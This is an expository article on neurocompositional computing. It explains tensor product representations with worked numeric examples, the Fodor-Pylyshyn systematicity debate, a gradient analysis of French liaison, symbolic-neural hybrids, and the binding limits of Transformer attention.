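# Neurocompositional computing: a research program for combining compositional structure with neural networks

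## What is neurocompositional computing?

Neurocompositional computing is a proposal about the kind of computation that human-level intelligence requires. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers at Johns Hopkins University, Microsoft Research and Northwestern University set it out in 2022. They hold that an intelligent system must encode information in a form that is both compositional, meaning that complicated things consist of simpler, reusable parts, and continuous, meaning that the encodings are made of real numbers that can change by tiny amounts. Neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, are inherently continuous, while logic, grammar and conventional computer programs are inherently compositional. In the researchers' view, the successful networks of the 2010s went part of the way toward combining the two properties, largely unnoticed, and networks designed to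 go further would be more reliable and easier to understand.

The difficulty is that the two kinds of system store even a single word in completely different ways.

### Vectors and symbols

A neural network consists of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, which scales the activity passing along it. Each unit adds up the scaled activity it receives and sends on a number that depends on the total. The network represents a word or a picture as a list of numbers called an activation vector, with one number for each unit in some layer. These numbers can be read as the coordinates of a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units.

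Distance in that space matters because the network computes similar results from nearby vectors. *Neurocompositional computing* (Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "lock" and "fasten". The two words turn up in similar contexts, so training places their vectors close together. In a drawing in the published version, one vector begins 2.1, 1.7 and the other 2.4, 1.7. Because the vectors are close, what the network learns about locking carries over to fastening.

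A neural network learns through small changes to its weights. For each input, training compares the network's output with the correct one and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For example, a single connection with a weight of 0.5 that receives an activity of 2 gives an output of 1.0. If the correct output is 1.4, raising the weight to 0.55 brings the output to 1.1, and after enough such steps the weight settles at 0.7. A large network adjusts billions of weights at once, including weights many layers away from the output. The method depends on continuity because a small change to a weight must have a small effect for training to keep finding slightly better weights until the error stops falling. If training goes well, the final weights also give correct outputs for inputs that were not in the training examples.

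Symbol structures work differently, because they record how parts are grouped as well as what the parts are. The English word "unlockable" can mean either "impossible to lock" or "possible to unlock". Both meanings have the same three parts in the same order, but the parts are grouped differently. In [un [lock able]], the prefix negates "lockable", while in [[un lock] able], the suffix attaches to the verb "unlock". A list of the three parts without the brackets would be identical for both meanings.

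The parts of such a structure are discrete. A symbol is either "lock" or something else, and it is either in the left-hand slot or not. No symbol lies one percent of the way from "lock" to "fasten", so nobody can improve a symbolic rule by making small adjustments to it. But symbolic rules are exact and general. One example in the 2022 paper is the rule that derives "q implies s" from "q implies r" and "r implies s". From "if it rains, I will drive" and "if I drive, I will need to charge the car", it derives "if it rains, I will need to charge the car". The rule works for any three statements, including ones nobody has combined before.

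### The two principles

A system satisfies the Compositionality Principle if it encodes complex information in structures built from simpler encodings, and processes a structure by combining the results of processing its parts. A program could store "unlockable" as a tree of parts but look up the meaning of the whole tree in a table. Only its encodings would be compositional, and it would fail on any tree missing from the table.

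A system satisfies the Continuity Principle if it encodes and processes information with real numbers that can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Neurocompositional computing satisfies both this principle and the Compositionality Principle in the same encodings. This excludes hybrids, in which a symbolic program and a separate neural network divide the work. Smolensky and colleagues reject hybrids because they think that in language and other central domains a single encoding must be both compositional and continuous. They base this claim largely on evidence about speech sounds.

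Compositionality matters because it makes compositional generalization possible, which is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly. Somebody who knows the verb "lock" and has met the suffix "-able" in "washable" and "readable" understands "lockable" on first hearing. Exposure could not replace this ability, because a thousand nouns and a hundred verbs already yield a hundred million sentences of the form noun, verb, noun, and nobody hears more than a tiny fraction of them. The 2022 paper finds the same ability throughout cognition, both in fast, unconscious processes such as seeing familiar objects in a new arrangement and in slow, deliberate ones such as playing chess from an unfamiliar starting position.

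To generalize from "lock" to "fasten", a network needs only to have similar vectors for the two words. Generalizing from "lock" to "lockable" is compositional, and it requires the encoding of the longer word to contain the shorter one in a form that the rest of the system can use. A network may do very well at the first kind of generalization and badly at the second.

### The Central Paradox and the challenge of 1988

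The mind arises from the brain, and the brain is a network of neurons, so the mind ought to be a neural computer. Yet since the grammarians and logicians of antiquity, scholars have precisely described what minds do in terms of structures made of parts. The mind therefore seems to be both a neural computer and a compositional one, which Smolensky and colleagues call the Central Paradox of Cognition. They cite Smolensky (1988), *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, as its origin. Connectionism was then the usual name for modeling the mind with neural networks. The models he had in mind were continuous systems whose numerical variables stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use.

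The sharpest statement of the problem came from the other side in the same year. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not be the right theory of the mind. They started from what they called systematicity. Any native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorized a phrase book might know only one of these sentences, because each line can be learned without the others. Native speakers know how to say both, and the obvious explanation is that the two sentences consist of the same parts combined by the same rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same argument about thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must share parts. A network whose internal states lack such parts doesn't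 explain why the two abilities occur together. If a network does have them, they held, it merely implements a symbolic machine, and the symbolic machine is the real theory of the mind.

That dilemma has shaped the debate ever since. *From Frege to chatGPT (2024)* describes the contrast in terms that fit current models. Classical symbolic architectures guarantee that familiar parts are available for new constructions, whereas neural networks are built without a strong assumption of this kind and rely on statistical regularities in the data.

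Smolensky began the work in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. He agreed that networks needed a way to represent strings, trees and sentences, but he did not want them to become symbolic programs running on unusual hardware, since such systems might be faster and more tolerant of faults but would be "just as brittle". He wanted to represent structure in patterns of activity spread over many units and to keep the usual neural processing, in which many soft constraints act in parallel.

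Smolensky also had to answer people on his own side, who might say that children learn to represent sentences without instruction, so a network could be left to learn this too. He replied, among other things, that the learning methods of 1990 were too weak, and that even if a network succeeded, researchers would still have to explain how its representation worked. The point about weak learning methods no longer holds, but the one about explanation has held up much better.

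### The proposal of 2022

Three decades later Smolensky, by then at Johns Hopkins and Microsoft Research, returned to the question with four co-authors: R. Thomas McCoy of Johns Hopkins, Roland Fernandez and Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft Research, and Matthew Goldrick, a linguist at Northwestern. They published two documents under nearly the same title. The examples above come from the first, a fifteen-page article in *AI Magazine*. *Neurocompositional computing in human and machine intelligence* is a 78-page tutorial for readers with no background in cognitive science or AI. Microsoft issued it as a technical report in May 2022.

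Both documents open by asking why AI disappointed for half a century and then suddenly succeeded. They accept the common answer, that researchers obtained vastly more computing power and data, but add a second cause. They argue that twentieth-century symbolic AI respected compositionality and violated continuity, while twentieth-century neural networks did the reverse. The two designs behind the later breakthroughs, convolutional networks for images and Transformers for text, both brought a limited amount of compositional structure into a continuous system. The documents claim that a deeper combination of the two principles will yield systems that are more robust, accurate and comprehensible, to the point where people can diagnose a network's errors from its internal states and correct its behavior by editing those states.

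These claims are not equally secure. There is a simple mathematical proof that a continuous system can encode compositional structure. It is much harder to establish that compositional structure accounts for a significant part of AI's recent success, because hardware, data and network design were all changing during the same period. The abstracts of both documents also refer to a "recent mathematical discovery" that reconciles the two principles. Its core is the construction from Smolensky's 1990 paper, although later results extended it from storing structures to computing with them.

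### Fillers, roles and a worked example

The construction is the tensor product representation, or TPR. It solves a problem described in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026). If a network encoded a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would receive the same encoding, because addition ignores order. So would 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. The network needs some way to tie each element to its position. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

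One fix is to give each word a separate, unrelated vector for each position, such as one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object, so that the sums differ. But the network would then need an entry for every pairing of a word with a position, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had already explained why the result would still be unsatisfying. If John-as-lover and John-as-beloved are both unanalyzed features, they are no more related to each other than either is to the feature "has a handle", so the two sentences about John and the girl would again have nothing in common.

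A TPR represents an element, called the filler, and its position, called the role, as separate vectors and then multiplies them. A role is a place in an abstract structure, such as the subject of a sentence or the denominator of a fraction, and need not be a place in space or time. Neural networks already routinely represented words as vectors, and the new idea was to give each role a vector too.

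Take the pair [lock able], the inner part of one reading of "unlockable". It has a left role, L, which "lock" fills, and a right role, R, which "able" fills. Real encodings use hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two apiece are enough to show the mechanism:

- lock = (1, 2)
- able = (3, −1)
- L = (0.6, 0.8)
- R = (0.8, −0.6)

Binding joins a filler's vector to a role's vector using the tensor product, written ⊗. The tensor product multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and puts the results in a grid, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. For "lock" in the left role, the top row is 1 × 0.6 and 1 × 0.8, and the bottom row is 2 × 0.6 and 2 × 0.8. The same operation produces a grid for "able" in the right role, and adding the two grids cell by cell gives the encoding of the pair.

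| Grid | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| lock ⊗ L | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| able ⊗ R | 2.4, −1.8 | −0.8, 0.6 |
| [lock able], the sum of the two grids above | 3.0, −1.0 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| [able lock], for comparison | 2.6, 1.8 | 1.0, −2.0 |

Four numbers now represent the whole pair, and they could be the activations of four units in a network. The grid is only a convenient way to write this vector.

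Both words can be recovered exactly from the numbers 3.0, −1.0, 0.4 and 2.2, even though neither is visible in them. Unbinding recovers a filler by multiplying the grid by a vector for its role. For the left role, this means multiplying each row by L, number by number, and adding the products. The top row gives 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.0, and the bottom row gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2.0. The result, (1, 2), is the vector for "lock". Multiplying by R gives (3, −1), the vector for "able".

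Multiplying by L turns the grid for "lock" into "lock" times L·L, where the dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the results. L·L is 0.36 + 0.64, or 1, so "lock" is unchanged. The grid for "able" turns into "able" times R·L, which is 0.48 − 0.48, or 0, so "able" adds nothing to the result.

Swapping the words to form [able lock] changes every cell of the grid. The rows become (2.6, 1.8) and (1.0, −2.0), and unbinding the left role returns "able". A plain sum of the two word vectors would be (4, 1) in either order.

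The example also shows how a TPR avoids the problem with John-as-lover. In the grid for "lock" in the left role, the two columns are (0.6, 1.2) and (0.8, 1.6), which are 0.6 and 0.8 times the vector (1, 2). When "lock" is in the right role, as in [un lock], the columns are 0.8 and −0.6 times that same vector. Because "lock" has the same vector in both roles, it can make the same contribution to the meaning of "lockable" as to that of "unlock". Smolensky and colleagues describe this as disentangling *what* from *where*. The construction makes the shared vector available but doesn't guarantee that a trained network will use it.

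### Blended roles

So far the grid has done only what a symbol structure does. But because roles are vectors, there are other vectors between them. The one halfway between L and R is (0.7, 0.1). Binding "lock" to this blend gives a grid with the rows (0.7, 0.1) and (1.4, 0.2). Unbinding with either L or R returns (0.5, 1), which is "lock" at half strength, so "lock" is half present on the left and half on the right.

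Fillers blend in the same way. The left role could hold (2, 0.5), the average of "lock" and "able", and the mixture can shift toward either word by arbitrarily small amounts. An ordinary symbol structure cannot represent such states. Smolensky and Goldrick think they occur in human languages. They analyze the *t* sound in the French *petit ami* as belonging partly to the end of one word and partly to the beginning of the next. A more practical consequence for neural networks is that training can adjust the roles in small steps, just as it adjusts everything else.

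### When unbinding is exact

In the worked example, L and R are at right angles and have length 1, which simplifies the arithmetic, but exact recovery does not require either property. Smolensky proved that every filler can be recovered exactly if each role in a structure has at most one filler and the vectors for the roles in use are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

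When the roles are not at right angles, unbinding requires a different vector. If L stays the same and R becomes (1, 0), the grid for [lock able] has the rows (3.6, 0.8) and (0.2, 1.6). Multiplying it by L gives (2.8, 1.4), which is "lock" plus an unwanted 0.6 times "able". Smolensky showed that, in general, the size of this intrusion equals the cosine of the angle between the two role vectors, times the length of the intruding role's vector divided by the length of the vector for the role being unbound. Roles with similar vectors are therefore the most easily confused. To prevent the intrusion, each role gets a special unbinding vector, chosen to give 1 when multiplied by that role's vector and 0 when multiplied by any other's. For the left role here, the unbinding vector is (0, 1.25), and multiplying the grid by it gives exactly (1, 2), the vector for "lock".

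A set of *n* role vectors can be linearly independent only if each vector has at least *n* numbers, so the two-number roles in the example cannot keep three positions perfectly separate. Beyond that limit, the encoding degrades gradually as fillers mix with one another, whereas a memory with a fixed set of slots would have no room for the next item. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can remain highly accurate in practice even when the roles are not independent.

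An encoding can become ambiguous when a role has more than one filler. Suppose a network must hold two pairs of letters at once, *ab* and *cd*, with "first" and "second" as the roles. Adding the two encodings puts *a* and *c* in the first role and *b* and *d* in the second, so the total is identical to the encoding of *ad* together with *cb*. Defining roles by neighbors, so that *a* fills the role "just before *b*", removes this ambiguity but creates others. If a letter's role consists of its neighbors on both sides, the strings *aaa* and *aaaa* contain the same set of bindings. The mathematics works equally well for any choice of roles, so anyone who says that a network uses a TPR also has to say which positions it distinguishes. That role scheme is a hypothesis and may be wrong.

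Nor could anyone spot a TPR by looking at a network's activations. McCoy and colleagues work with a slightly more general form, in which a further step stretches, rotates, shifts and resizes the summed grid:

encoding = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here each f is a filler vector, each r is the vector of its role, W is a table of numbers that mixes the cells of the grid, and b is a fixed vector added at the end. After this step the individual numbers may look like noise, but the geometric relations among the encodings of different structures can remain intact. A neural network can easily undo this kind of transformation, although a human reader cannot do it by eye. Smolensky and colleagues add that many rival schemes for binding in neural networks are TPRs compressed by such a transformation.

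A filler can be a structure. To encode [un [lock able]], one binds the grid for [lock able] to the right-hand role of a larger pair, but the encoding grows with every level of nesting.

### Three generations

The 2022 paper calls neural computing over TPRs NECST, for Neurally-Encoded Compositionally-Structured Tensor computing, and groups past and future systems into three generations. In the first generation, which includes convolutional networks and ordinary Transformers, compositional structure is implicit in the architecture. In the second generation, networks build explicit TPR encodings, usually with fillers and roles learned in training. In the third generation, which the paper describes as future work, the processing is also designed to exploit those encodings.

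They argued that a third generation was necessary because the gains from the second were "clearly still short of those expected from full compositional abilities". The first reason they gave for this shortfall was that nothing in the design of the second-generation networks explicitly pushed them to use the separation between *what* and *where*.

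## Why would intelligence need both principles at once?

The case for neurocompositional computing starts from a diagnosis of twentieth-century AI. Smolensky and colleagues reason in four steps:

1. Symbolic AI had compositionality without continuity. Its programs could go from "lock" to "lockable", but not easily to "fasten", because the two verbs were unrelated symbols.
2. The neural networks of the period had continuity without compositionality, and their strengths and weaknesses were the reverse.
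3. People generalize in both ways, so the computation behind human intelligence must follow both principles.
4. In central areas of cognition, such as language, a single encoding follows both principles, so a hybrid would not be enough.

### What the complementary failures show

Each family of systems lacked a principle that the other had, but this doesn't show that the missing principle caused the failures. Symbolic programs also depended on handwritten knowledge, and the networks of the 1980s were tiny by present standards and learned from very little data. In *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues instead attribute the symbolic programs' lack of common sense to their symbols having no connection to the things they stood for. Replacing each symbol with a vector would not by itself supply that connection.

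Going from "lock" to "fasten" doesn't strictly require real numbers either. A symbolic program can apply what it knows about one verb to the other if its thesaurus lists both as ways of closing things. But somebody has to write the thesaurus and decide where each category ends, whereas a network can learn degrees of similarity from text. The better argument for continuity is that learning by small corrections requires quantities that can change a little at a time. Even then, "arbitrarily small" changes are an idealization, since digital computers store numbers with limited precision and fine steps are enough in practice.

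Later work has weakened the link between neural networks' earlier failures and their lack of built-in structure. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) attributes recent gains in compositionality partly to scale and partly to training. One such training method is meta-learning, in which a network practices on many small tasks, each with its own rules, until it can learn new rules from a few examples. This practice made even small networks better at combining familiar parts. The networks may have formed compositional encodings that nobody designed, so the result is compatible with the Compositionality Principle, but it counts against the further idea that engineers must build the structure in.

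O'Reilly and colleagues also argue for combining opposite strengths without relying on the history of AI. A system that memorized every situation and the right response to it would handle exceptions perfectly but couldn't handle new situations. A system that processed each feature separately could handle any new combination, but no feature could change the meaning of another. It would have trouble with "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", where the first word changes the meaning of the next two. An intelligent system therefore needs something in between. However, this is an argument for sensitivity to context, which doesn't require continuity, since the memorized list is entirely discrete and as sensitive to context as a system can be.

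The premise about people needs qualifying too. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule has been broken. They do well when the rule concerns who may drink in a bar, and much worse when the same logical problem is abstract. Defenders of symbolic theories answer that people have the underlying competence but sometimes fail to show it. O'Reilly and colleagues reply that commercial symbolic programs have few such performance limits, yet struggle with practical reasoning that people find effortless. Limited compositionality is consistent with the view of Smolensky and colleagues, who claim only that compositional structures closely approximate human cognition.

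Still, a mind could have both strengths with two kinds of machinery. Ruling that out requires evidence of a single encoding that is both compositional and continuous, and the most detailed evidence comes from French.

### The *t* in "petit ami"

French speakers pronounce the final *t* of *petit* ("small") in *petit ami* but not in *petit copain*, though both literally mean "little friend". They also leave it out before *héros* ("hero"), which begins with a vowel sound, as *ami* does, but belongs to a class of words before which the final consonant stays silent. Linguists call a consonant that is pronounced only before certain words a liaison consonant, and they have long disagreed about where speakers store it.

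The traditional answer follows the spelling and makes the *t* the last sound of *petit*. This gives a simple explanation of why a *t* appears after *petit* and a *z* after *les*. The rival answer puts the consonant at the start of the second word, so that *ami* has several stored forms: *tami*, *zami* as in *les amis*, *nami* as in *un ami*, and plain *ami*. Mistakes by both children and older readers favor this view. At around 20 months, children use these forms interchangeably and say things like *joli nami* for *joli ami* ("pretty friend"). Smolensky and Goldrick, in *Gradient Symbolic Representations in Grammar*, cite a study in which high-school students reading aloud put the wrong consonant between two words 81 times. The wrong consonant was always *z*, *t* or *n*, as if the students had picked the wrong stored form of the second word.

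Smolensky and Goldrick propose that speakers store the consonant in both words, at partial strength. They call this strength activity, and an ordinary sound has an activity of 1. In their analysis, *petit* ends in a *t* with an activity of 0.5, and *ami* begins with a blend of *t*, *z* and *n* at 0.3 each. When a speaker says the words together, the two weak *t*s can merge into one with an activity of 0.8. The grammar assigns a score to each possible pronunciation, and speakers use the one with the highest score. The score falls by 10 points for each unit of activity that a pronounced sound lacks, and rises by 2 points for each unit of stored activity that is pronounced.

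| Pronunciation of *petit ami* | Missing activity | Stored activity pronounced | Other points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No *t* | 0 | 0 | −0.9, because a syllable starts without a consonant | −0.9 |
| *t* from both words | 0.2, costing 2.0 | 0.8, earning 1.6 | +1.0, because the start of *ami* lines up with a syllable; −0.7 for merging two sounds | −0.1 |
| *t* from *petit* alone | 0.5, costing 5.0 | 0.5, earning 1.0 | 0 | −4.0 |

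The form with the merged *t* scores best. *Copain* and *héros* have no weak *t*, so pronouncing one before them would lose 5 points for the missing half, and speakers leave it out. In *joli ami* the only weak consonants are those of *ami*, and 0.3 is too little for one to be pronounced.

The analysis requires both weak copies of the *t* at once, which a TPR makes possible by binding one filler to a mixture of two roles. If the *t* instead belonged fully to *petit* on some occasions and to the other word on the rest, speakers would sometimes pronounce it in *petit copain*, as they always do in the feminine *petite copine*. Smolensky, Goldrick and Mathis, in *Optimization and Quantization in Gradient Symbol Systems*, cite instrumental measurements of speech errors and regular sound alternations as further signs that speech sounds are partly continuous in the mind.

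Smolensky and Goldrick worked out the weights in their grammar of French liaison by hand, and they set aside disputes about whether some of the patterns they explain are real. *Learning a model of gradient French liaison* replaced the hand calculation with a learning procedure, which derived all 55 examples correctly, but these were the same examples it had learned from. Its activities for the two weak *t*s were 0.48 and 0.09, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 in the earlier analysis, so the amounts depend heavily on the rest of the grammar. Tessier and Jesney (2021) provided a more independent check in *Learning French liaison with Gradient Symbolic Representations*. They compared the errors of simulated learners with those of French children and found them "encouragingly similar".

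Linguists can also explain liaison without blended sounds, for example by keeping every sound whole and letting the strength of the rules vary from word to word. Nelson (2020), in *Joint learning of constraint weights and gradient inputs in Gradient Symbolic Computation*, proved that any grammar with partially active stored sounds can be rewritten in this form. Suppose the penalty for dropping a full *t* is 2 points, so the penalty for dropping a half-active one is 1. A grammar with a whole *t* gives the same result if it lowers the penalty by one point for *petit*. The rewritten grammar may need an unwieldy number of such adjustments, and *Learning a model of gradient French liaison* presents the gradient account as a way to avoid them. Still, Nelson's proof shows that the pronunciations alone cannot settle whether the continuity is in the encoding or in the rules.

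Another explanation is that speakers tend to keep a word close to the way they say it by itself, and neither *petit* nor *ami* has the *t* when spoken alone. The *t* therefore fits badly into either word and behaves partly like a final consonant and partly like an initial one. On this account the sounds are whole, and only words like *petit* need two stored forms.

Quebec French offers a way to compare the two accounts. Speakers there often turn *t* into *ts* before the vowel *i*. They do this with 99 percent of *t*s at the start of a word, 66 percent of liaison *t*s and 37 percent of ordinary *t*s at the end of a word. The gradient account gets this order wrong, although the middle figure looks like what a blended consonant would produce. In that account, weak sounds change more easily than full ones, so liaison *t*s, which are weak, should become *ts* more often than initial *t*s. The account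 based on isolated pronunciations gets the order right, but it doesn't explain why liaison is more frequent with some words than with others, which the gradient account partly does.

### From speech sounds to reasoning

Even if the blended *t* is real, in Smolensky and Goldrick's analysis only the stored sounds of words are blends, and every resulting pronunciation is discrete. They predicted that blends matter throughout cognition but were still trying to work out what the blends might do. They reported that the same framework had accounted for some patterns in the speech of people who mix two languages, which extends it beyond individual sounds but not beyond language.

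Deductive reasoning is an especially hard case. O'Reilly and colleagues give the example of arguing that a feather is light, that what is light cannot be dark, and that a feather therefore cannot be dark. The argument fails because "light" changes its meaning halfway through. A valid proof needs each symbol to keep exactly the same meaning throughout, so a gradual drift in meaning would ruin it. People can learn to reason this strictly, although it takes effort. Results from the Wason task show that familiar content affects ordinary reasoning, but a mind could produce this effect by combining discrete structures with memories of similar situations.

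Vision is a better candidate because spatial relations can change smoothly, as when somebody moves a painting that hangs 1.2 meters above a table and half a meter to its left. But a symbolic program can also represent this by attaching the two distances to an ordinary relation. Extending the argument from French would require a case in vision or reasoning where one element occupies two positions at once and the blend predicts people's behavior better than a discrete structure with numbers attached. The French *t* is the only real example of such a blend that Smolensky and colleagues describe in the 2022 article.

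### The case for hybrids

If blends occur only in language, hybrids remain a serious option for reasoning, and they have a good record there. One common kind pairs a language model with a proof checker and has produced many recent computer-checked results in mathematics. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker, a conventional program, tests every step against the rules of logic. If a step fails, the model tries again. In other systems, the model writes a program and a computer runs it. Smolensky and colleagues say a hybrid is viable only if the compositional and continuous parts of a task separate cleanly, and here they largely do. Choosing what to try next benefits from a graded sense of what has worked on similar problems, while checking requires exactness.

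Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tried a looser combination on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a hidden change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Their program AlexNot contains no neural network. It searches for the short programs that best account for the examples, and it solved 13.33 percent of the public puzzles using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each. They then combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest. The combination scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, and they concluded that it was better than either system alone. The two systems did not share an encoding, so the gain suggests that they are good at different puzzles.

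O'Reilly and colleagues argue that evolutionarily older brain areas are strongly sensitive to context, while the prefrontal cortex, working with the basal ganglia, handles information more combinatorially. The brain relies on the context-sensitive systems first and turns to slow, step-by-step processing when they find no match. Their model of the prefrontal system could process items in roles that were new for those items. However, all of these systems are neural, and none is completely combinatorial. A brain organized this way could use TPRs in one region and a different kind of representation in another.

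*Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (Soulos, Conklin and colleagues, 2024), which shares three of the 2022 proposal's five authors, argues that hybrid systems inherit the weaknesses of symbolic AI. In these hybrids, the main computation is symbolic and a neural network only sets the parameters. They can generalize impressively to new combinations, but they are often brittle and hard to scale. One related system derives a grammar from its training data and falls back on a neural language model when the grammar fails. The computation needed to derive the grammar rises so steeply with the amount of data and the length of the sequences that the method has limited use on larger tasks. Soulos and colleagues prefer unified systems, such as their differentiable tree machines, in which each operation on a symbol structure is also a piece of vector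 arithmetic. They acknowledge that their own system can still generalize badly, because an ordinary Transformer chooses the operations.

This objection is convincing for a system that must fit every input to a grammar. It is much weaker for a language model that calls a proof checker, because the model can work without the checker on other kinds of tasks. But the checker only verifies proofs, so the model still has to write a correctly nested formal proof. A person or program also has to translate the original question into the formal language, and the checker cannot verify that the translation is faithful. The success of these pairs therefore doesn't show that the neural half can do without compositional encodings. A good hybrid might well include a neurocompositional network.

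### Eliminating symbols or implementing them

Some researchers deny that a new kind of computing is needed. On the eliminative view, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland put forward in 1986, the success of neural networks means that psychologists can drop symbols and compositional structure from their theories of the mind, and engineers need not design such structure into networks. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes a recent version of this view that draws on the work of Steven Piantadosi. It compares language to a financial market or an insect colony, whose behavior emerges from many interactions rather than a few simple principles. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) keeps a limited role for symbols. It holds that people think with patterns of neural activity, and use symbols to communicate and to describe and justify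 their thinking to themselves.

Griffiths and colleagues partly agree. They think modern networks undermine the old argument that human thought must use symbols, but they note that those networks learned from data, such as sentences and computer code, that symbolic systems produced. They therefore still use symbols to describe the problem a mind has to solve, and look to neural networks to explain how the mind solves it.

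Fodor and Pylyshyn's implementational view is that a successful network merely runs a symbolic system. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, don't fully accept that conclusion, but they defend the argument about systematicity behind it. They imagine a language with two names, *a* and *b*, one relation, *R*, and four sentences (*aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*). A network could store the sentences as a list and behave perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four. A symbolic system would explain it, because leaving one out would take an extra rule. Successful behavior alone therefore can't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, because they were asking for an explanation.

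The best reason to build structure into a network deliberately is that a design that makes the network bind the same two vectors to the same two roles explains why the four abilities occur together. That explanation still has to be found when a network merely happens to learn all four.

Such a design is close to the implementational view but differs from it by allowing blends. If a network only put whole fillers in whole roles, a symbolic program would describe it completely, and Fodor and Pylyshyn could dismiss the vectors as a detail of the hardware. If blends contribute to the computation, as in the analysis of *petit ami*, the symbolic description is only approximately true. McCoy and colleagues take this middle position on trained networks, arguing that symbols are central to explaining what the networks compute but that the networks implement symbol systems only approximately. Griffiths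 and colleagues also expect an answer between elimination and implementation, and they think locating it will require studying the internal states of networks that succeed at symbolic tasks.

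## What do convolutional networks and Transformers lack, according to the diagnosis?

Convolutional networks and Transformers belong to the first generation of neurocompositional computing because their designs contain some compositional structure. Smolensky and colleagues think this structure is too limited for reasoning and language. A convolutional network has only spatial structure, while a Transformer computes more abstract structure but, they argue, doesn't keep it.

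### Patches of an image

A convolutional network analyzes a picture with feature detectors, each of which responds strongly to one pattern, such as a vertical edge. A detector applies the same weights to every patch of the picture, and its responses form a grid with the same layout. The next layer applies its own detectors to patches of that grid, so each covers a larger area of the picture. If one layer detects eyes and mouths, a later one can detect a face as two eyes above a mouth.

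A convolutional network is compositional because it builds its analysis of the whole image from its analyses of the parts. It also generalizes across locations, since a detector that has learned to find an eye on the left of a picture will find one on the right. In terms of fillers and roles, the location is the role and the detectors' responses there are the filler.

However, the design provides only locations as roles. A plan may contain nested sub-plans, and none of these is above or to the left of another. Position is not enough even for words, since a grid that follows the layout of "unlockable" is identical for both of the word's readings.

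Smolensky and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are "clearly unable" to capture abstract structure. This is too strong if it means that no such network could compute the right answer, because they also note that neural networks can approximate any function from vectors to vectors to any desired accuracy. It is safer to say that convolution builds in spatial structure and the network has to learn every other kind from data.

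### How attention links words

A Transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a vector for each. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token's vector with information from other tokens. The layer first multiplies each vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of token *t* with the key of every token *i*. The better they match, the more of *i*'s value goes to *t*:

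weight(t, i) = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √d)

output(t) = Σ_i weight(t, i) v_i

Here q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, *d* is the number of entries in a key, and exp(x) is 2.718… raised to the power x. The division makes the weights for each receiving token add up to 1.

Suppose that in "cats chase dogs" the query of "chase" has a match of 3 with the key of "cats" and 0 with the other two keys, after dividing by √d. The exponentials are about 20.1, 1 and 1, so the weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. "Chase" therefore receives mostly the value of "cats". With some invented numbers for the other two words, the full set of weights might look like this:

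| Receiving token | From "cats" | From "chase" | From "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| chase | 0.91 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| dogs | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

These weights define a graph whose points are the tokens, and each weight is the strength of an arrow from one token to another. A layer usually computes several graphs at once, each with its own set of matrices, called an attention head. *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, 2019) describes a layer as one graph in which each arrow is labeled with its head's number. One head might connect verbs to their subjects, and another might connect verbs to their objects.

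These graphs change with every input and can link distant words, unlike the grid of a convolutional network. In trained models, the arrows partly match relations between words that linguists had proposed. Smolensky and colleagues therefore accept that such graphs could in principle capture abstract structure.

### The graph that disappears

Smolensky and colleagues object that a layer uses its graph to move information but passes only the updated vectors to the next layer, not the table of weights. The vector for "chase" now contains information from "cats", but the design doesn't require it to record that "cats" was the subject. They argue that the rest of the network can use the graph only if an activation vector encodes it.

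Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues illustrate the problem with the expressions (a/b)/(c/d) and (a/d)/(c/b). They consider a simplified Transformer with one head and no processing besides attention. For the first expression, position *a* receives information from *b*, and position *c* receives information from *d*. A Transformer adds what attention delivers to the vector that is already there, so the new vectors are:

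a′ = a + Mb

c′ = c + Md

M stands for the matrices that the delivered information passes through. In the next layer, another position gives equal weight to *a′* and *c′*, and receives:

½N(a + c + Mb + Md)

N stands for the second layer's matrices. For the other expression, *a* receives *d* and *c* receives *b*, but the sum is the same, so we cannot tell from the final vector which denominator belonged to which numerator. This is the binding problem again, one layer up. The TP-Transformer avoids it by multiplying what each symbol receives by a role vector before adding.

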